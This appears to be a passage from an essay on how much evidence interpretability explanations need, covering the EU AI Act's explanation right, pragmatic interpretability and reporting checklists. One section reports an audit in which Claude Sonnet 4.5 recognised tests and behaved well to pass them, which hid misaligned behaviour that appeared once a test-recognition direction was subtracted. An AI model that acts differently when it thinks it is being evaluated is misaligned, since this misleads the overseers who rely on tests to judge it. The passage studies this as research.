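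The EU's AI Act adds a second individual right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. When a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems, the person affected can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

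Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical reach is unclear. It covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The Act will cover most systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request for an explanation.

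The same regulation postponed until December 2027 the duty to file technical documentation on these systems' general logic. A provider could describe that logic correctly without explaining CK's own result to her. None of these provisions sets a probability that an explanation must reach.

### Internal evidence in a developer's audit

Developers also use internal evidence to decide whether to trust their own tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in activation space associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly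 8%.

This is evidence about a behaviour, and it gave good reason to distrust the 0%. The threshold for distrusting it was presumably low. If releasing a misaligned model is 19 times as bad as running unnecessary tests, the developer should investigate once there is a 5% chance that the score is misleading. Treating 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour would require more evidence. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, which suggests that the true rate could be higher, but changing the activations might itself cause some bad behaviour. It would be useful to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size and see whether the rate also rises.

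The figures are much weaker evidence about any single transcript. Suppose both rates came from the same 100 test conversations. The model behaved well in all 100 originally and in 92 after the subtraction, so the subtraction changed its behaviour in 8. For a conversation picked at random, there is only an 8% chance that the model would have misbehaved without this signal. To show that the model behaved well in a particular conversation only because it recognised a test, a researcher would have to rerun that conversation without the signal.

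### Whether usefulness is enough

Nanda and colleagues see the Sonnet audit as a model for the field. Their team has moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. A proxy task is good if success at it would change your mind about whether you had made progress towards the goal.

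They reached this view partly through their work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. They had mainly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features, and found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, they had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

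With this approach, a developer deciding whether to subtract a direction during an audit needs to know how the subtraction changes the test results, but may not need a full account of how the model recognises tests. In terms of the formula, the developer estimates the harms and benefits of an action directly, instead of first estimating the probability that an explanation is true.

But "this tool works" is also a claim about a behaviour, and it may not hold outside the cases someone has tried. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that predict a concept accurately even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour, and to circuits that are brittle to changes in the input. They see causal analysis as complementing the pragmatic approach, because researchers can use it to specify when success on a proxy should carry over to other settings.

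*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, broadly supports the approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal. A proxy failed this way in the Sonnet audit, where the alignment tests stopped measuring alignment while the score kept improving. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is more critical and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

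Usefulness is a better standard for tools than for explanations owed to individuals. A bank's explanations might help most rejected applicants improve their chances and still be wrong about CK. She has a legal right to an explanation of the principles the firm actually applied to her.

### What to report

Several proposals would make it easier to judge whether an explanation is good enough for a given use. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the target quantity, the interventions they used and which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. Mahale proposes requiring a minimum share of analyses to agree. This rule is simple to apply, but the share that agree is not the probability that a claim is true, and a fixed minimum ignores how serious an error would be. Mahale also cites Lan and colleagues, who called for auditing standards that would allow findings to be certified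 for safety-critical uses. They did so because two papers had reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third had found both partly correct but impossible to compare.

The most detailed proposal is the online framework that includes *Interpretive Validity*. Its three readings of "name mover", described earlier, correspond to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels. The framework requires researchers to label each claim as computational (what problem a component solves), algorithmic (what procedure it follows) or implementational (which weights or activations carry out the procedure), and to provide the evidence that level needs. They also have to test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, or report that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In each sentence, they may claim only as much as the weakest evidence behind it supports.

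These labels describe the depth of an explanation, not its scope, so they don't show whether a claim covers one output, one behaviour or many models. The framework sometimes mixes depth and scope. For a computational claim, one of its tables requires tests across different kinds of prompt, while another also requires tests across architectures. Testing across architectures makes sense for a claim about language models in general, but a claim about what an attention head does in GPT-2 small doesn't depend on other models.

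A checklist organised by scope could be quite short:

| Report | One output | One behaviour | A class of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | The model version, the exact input and output, and any random draws | The distribution of inputs, the measure of success, and whether the claim is about an average or a majority | The boundary of the class and the criterion for "the same mechanism" |
| The test | The component, the replacement values and what stayed fixed | The ablation method, the connections kept and how errors were averaged | The rule for finding the mechanism and how often it misses one |
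| The search | How many candidates the researcher tried and how many had the same effect | All the prompts and templates, including failures | All the models and their families, including exceptions |
| A chance to fail | A prediction about an intervention nobody had yet run | Results on new templates | Results on models that played no part in the search |
| A rival | Another component or pathway that could have produced the output | Another account of what the components do | Another mechanism that would give the same behaviour |

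At every level, researchers should also give a rough probability for the claim, name the use they had in mind and say which error they considered worse. Someone who wants to use the explanation differently can then reweight the errors in the formula and decide whether the evidence is still enough.
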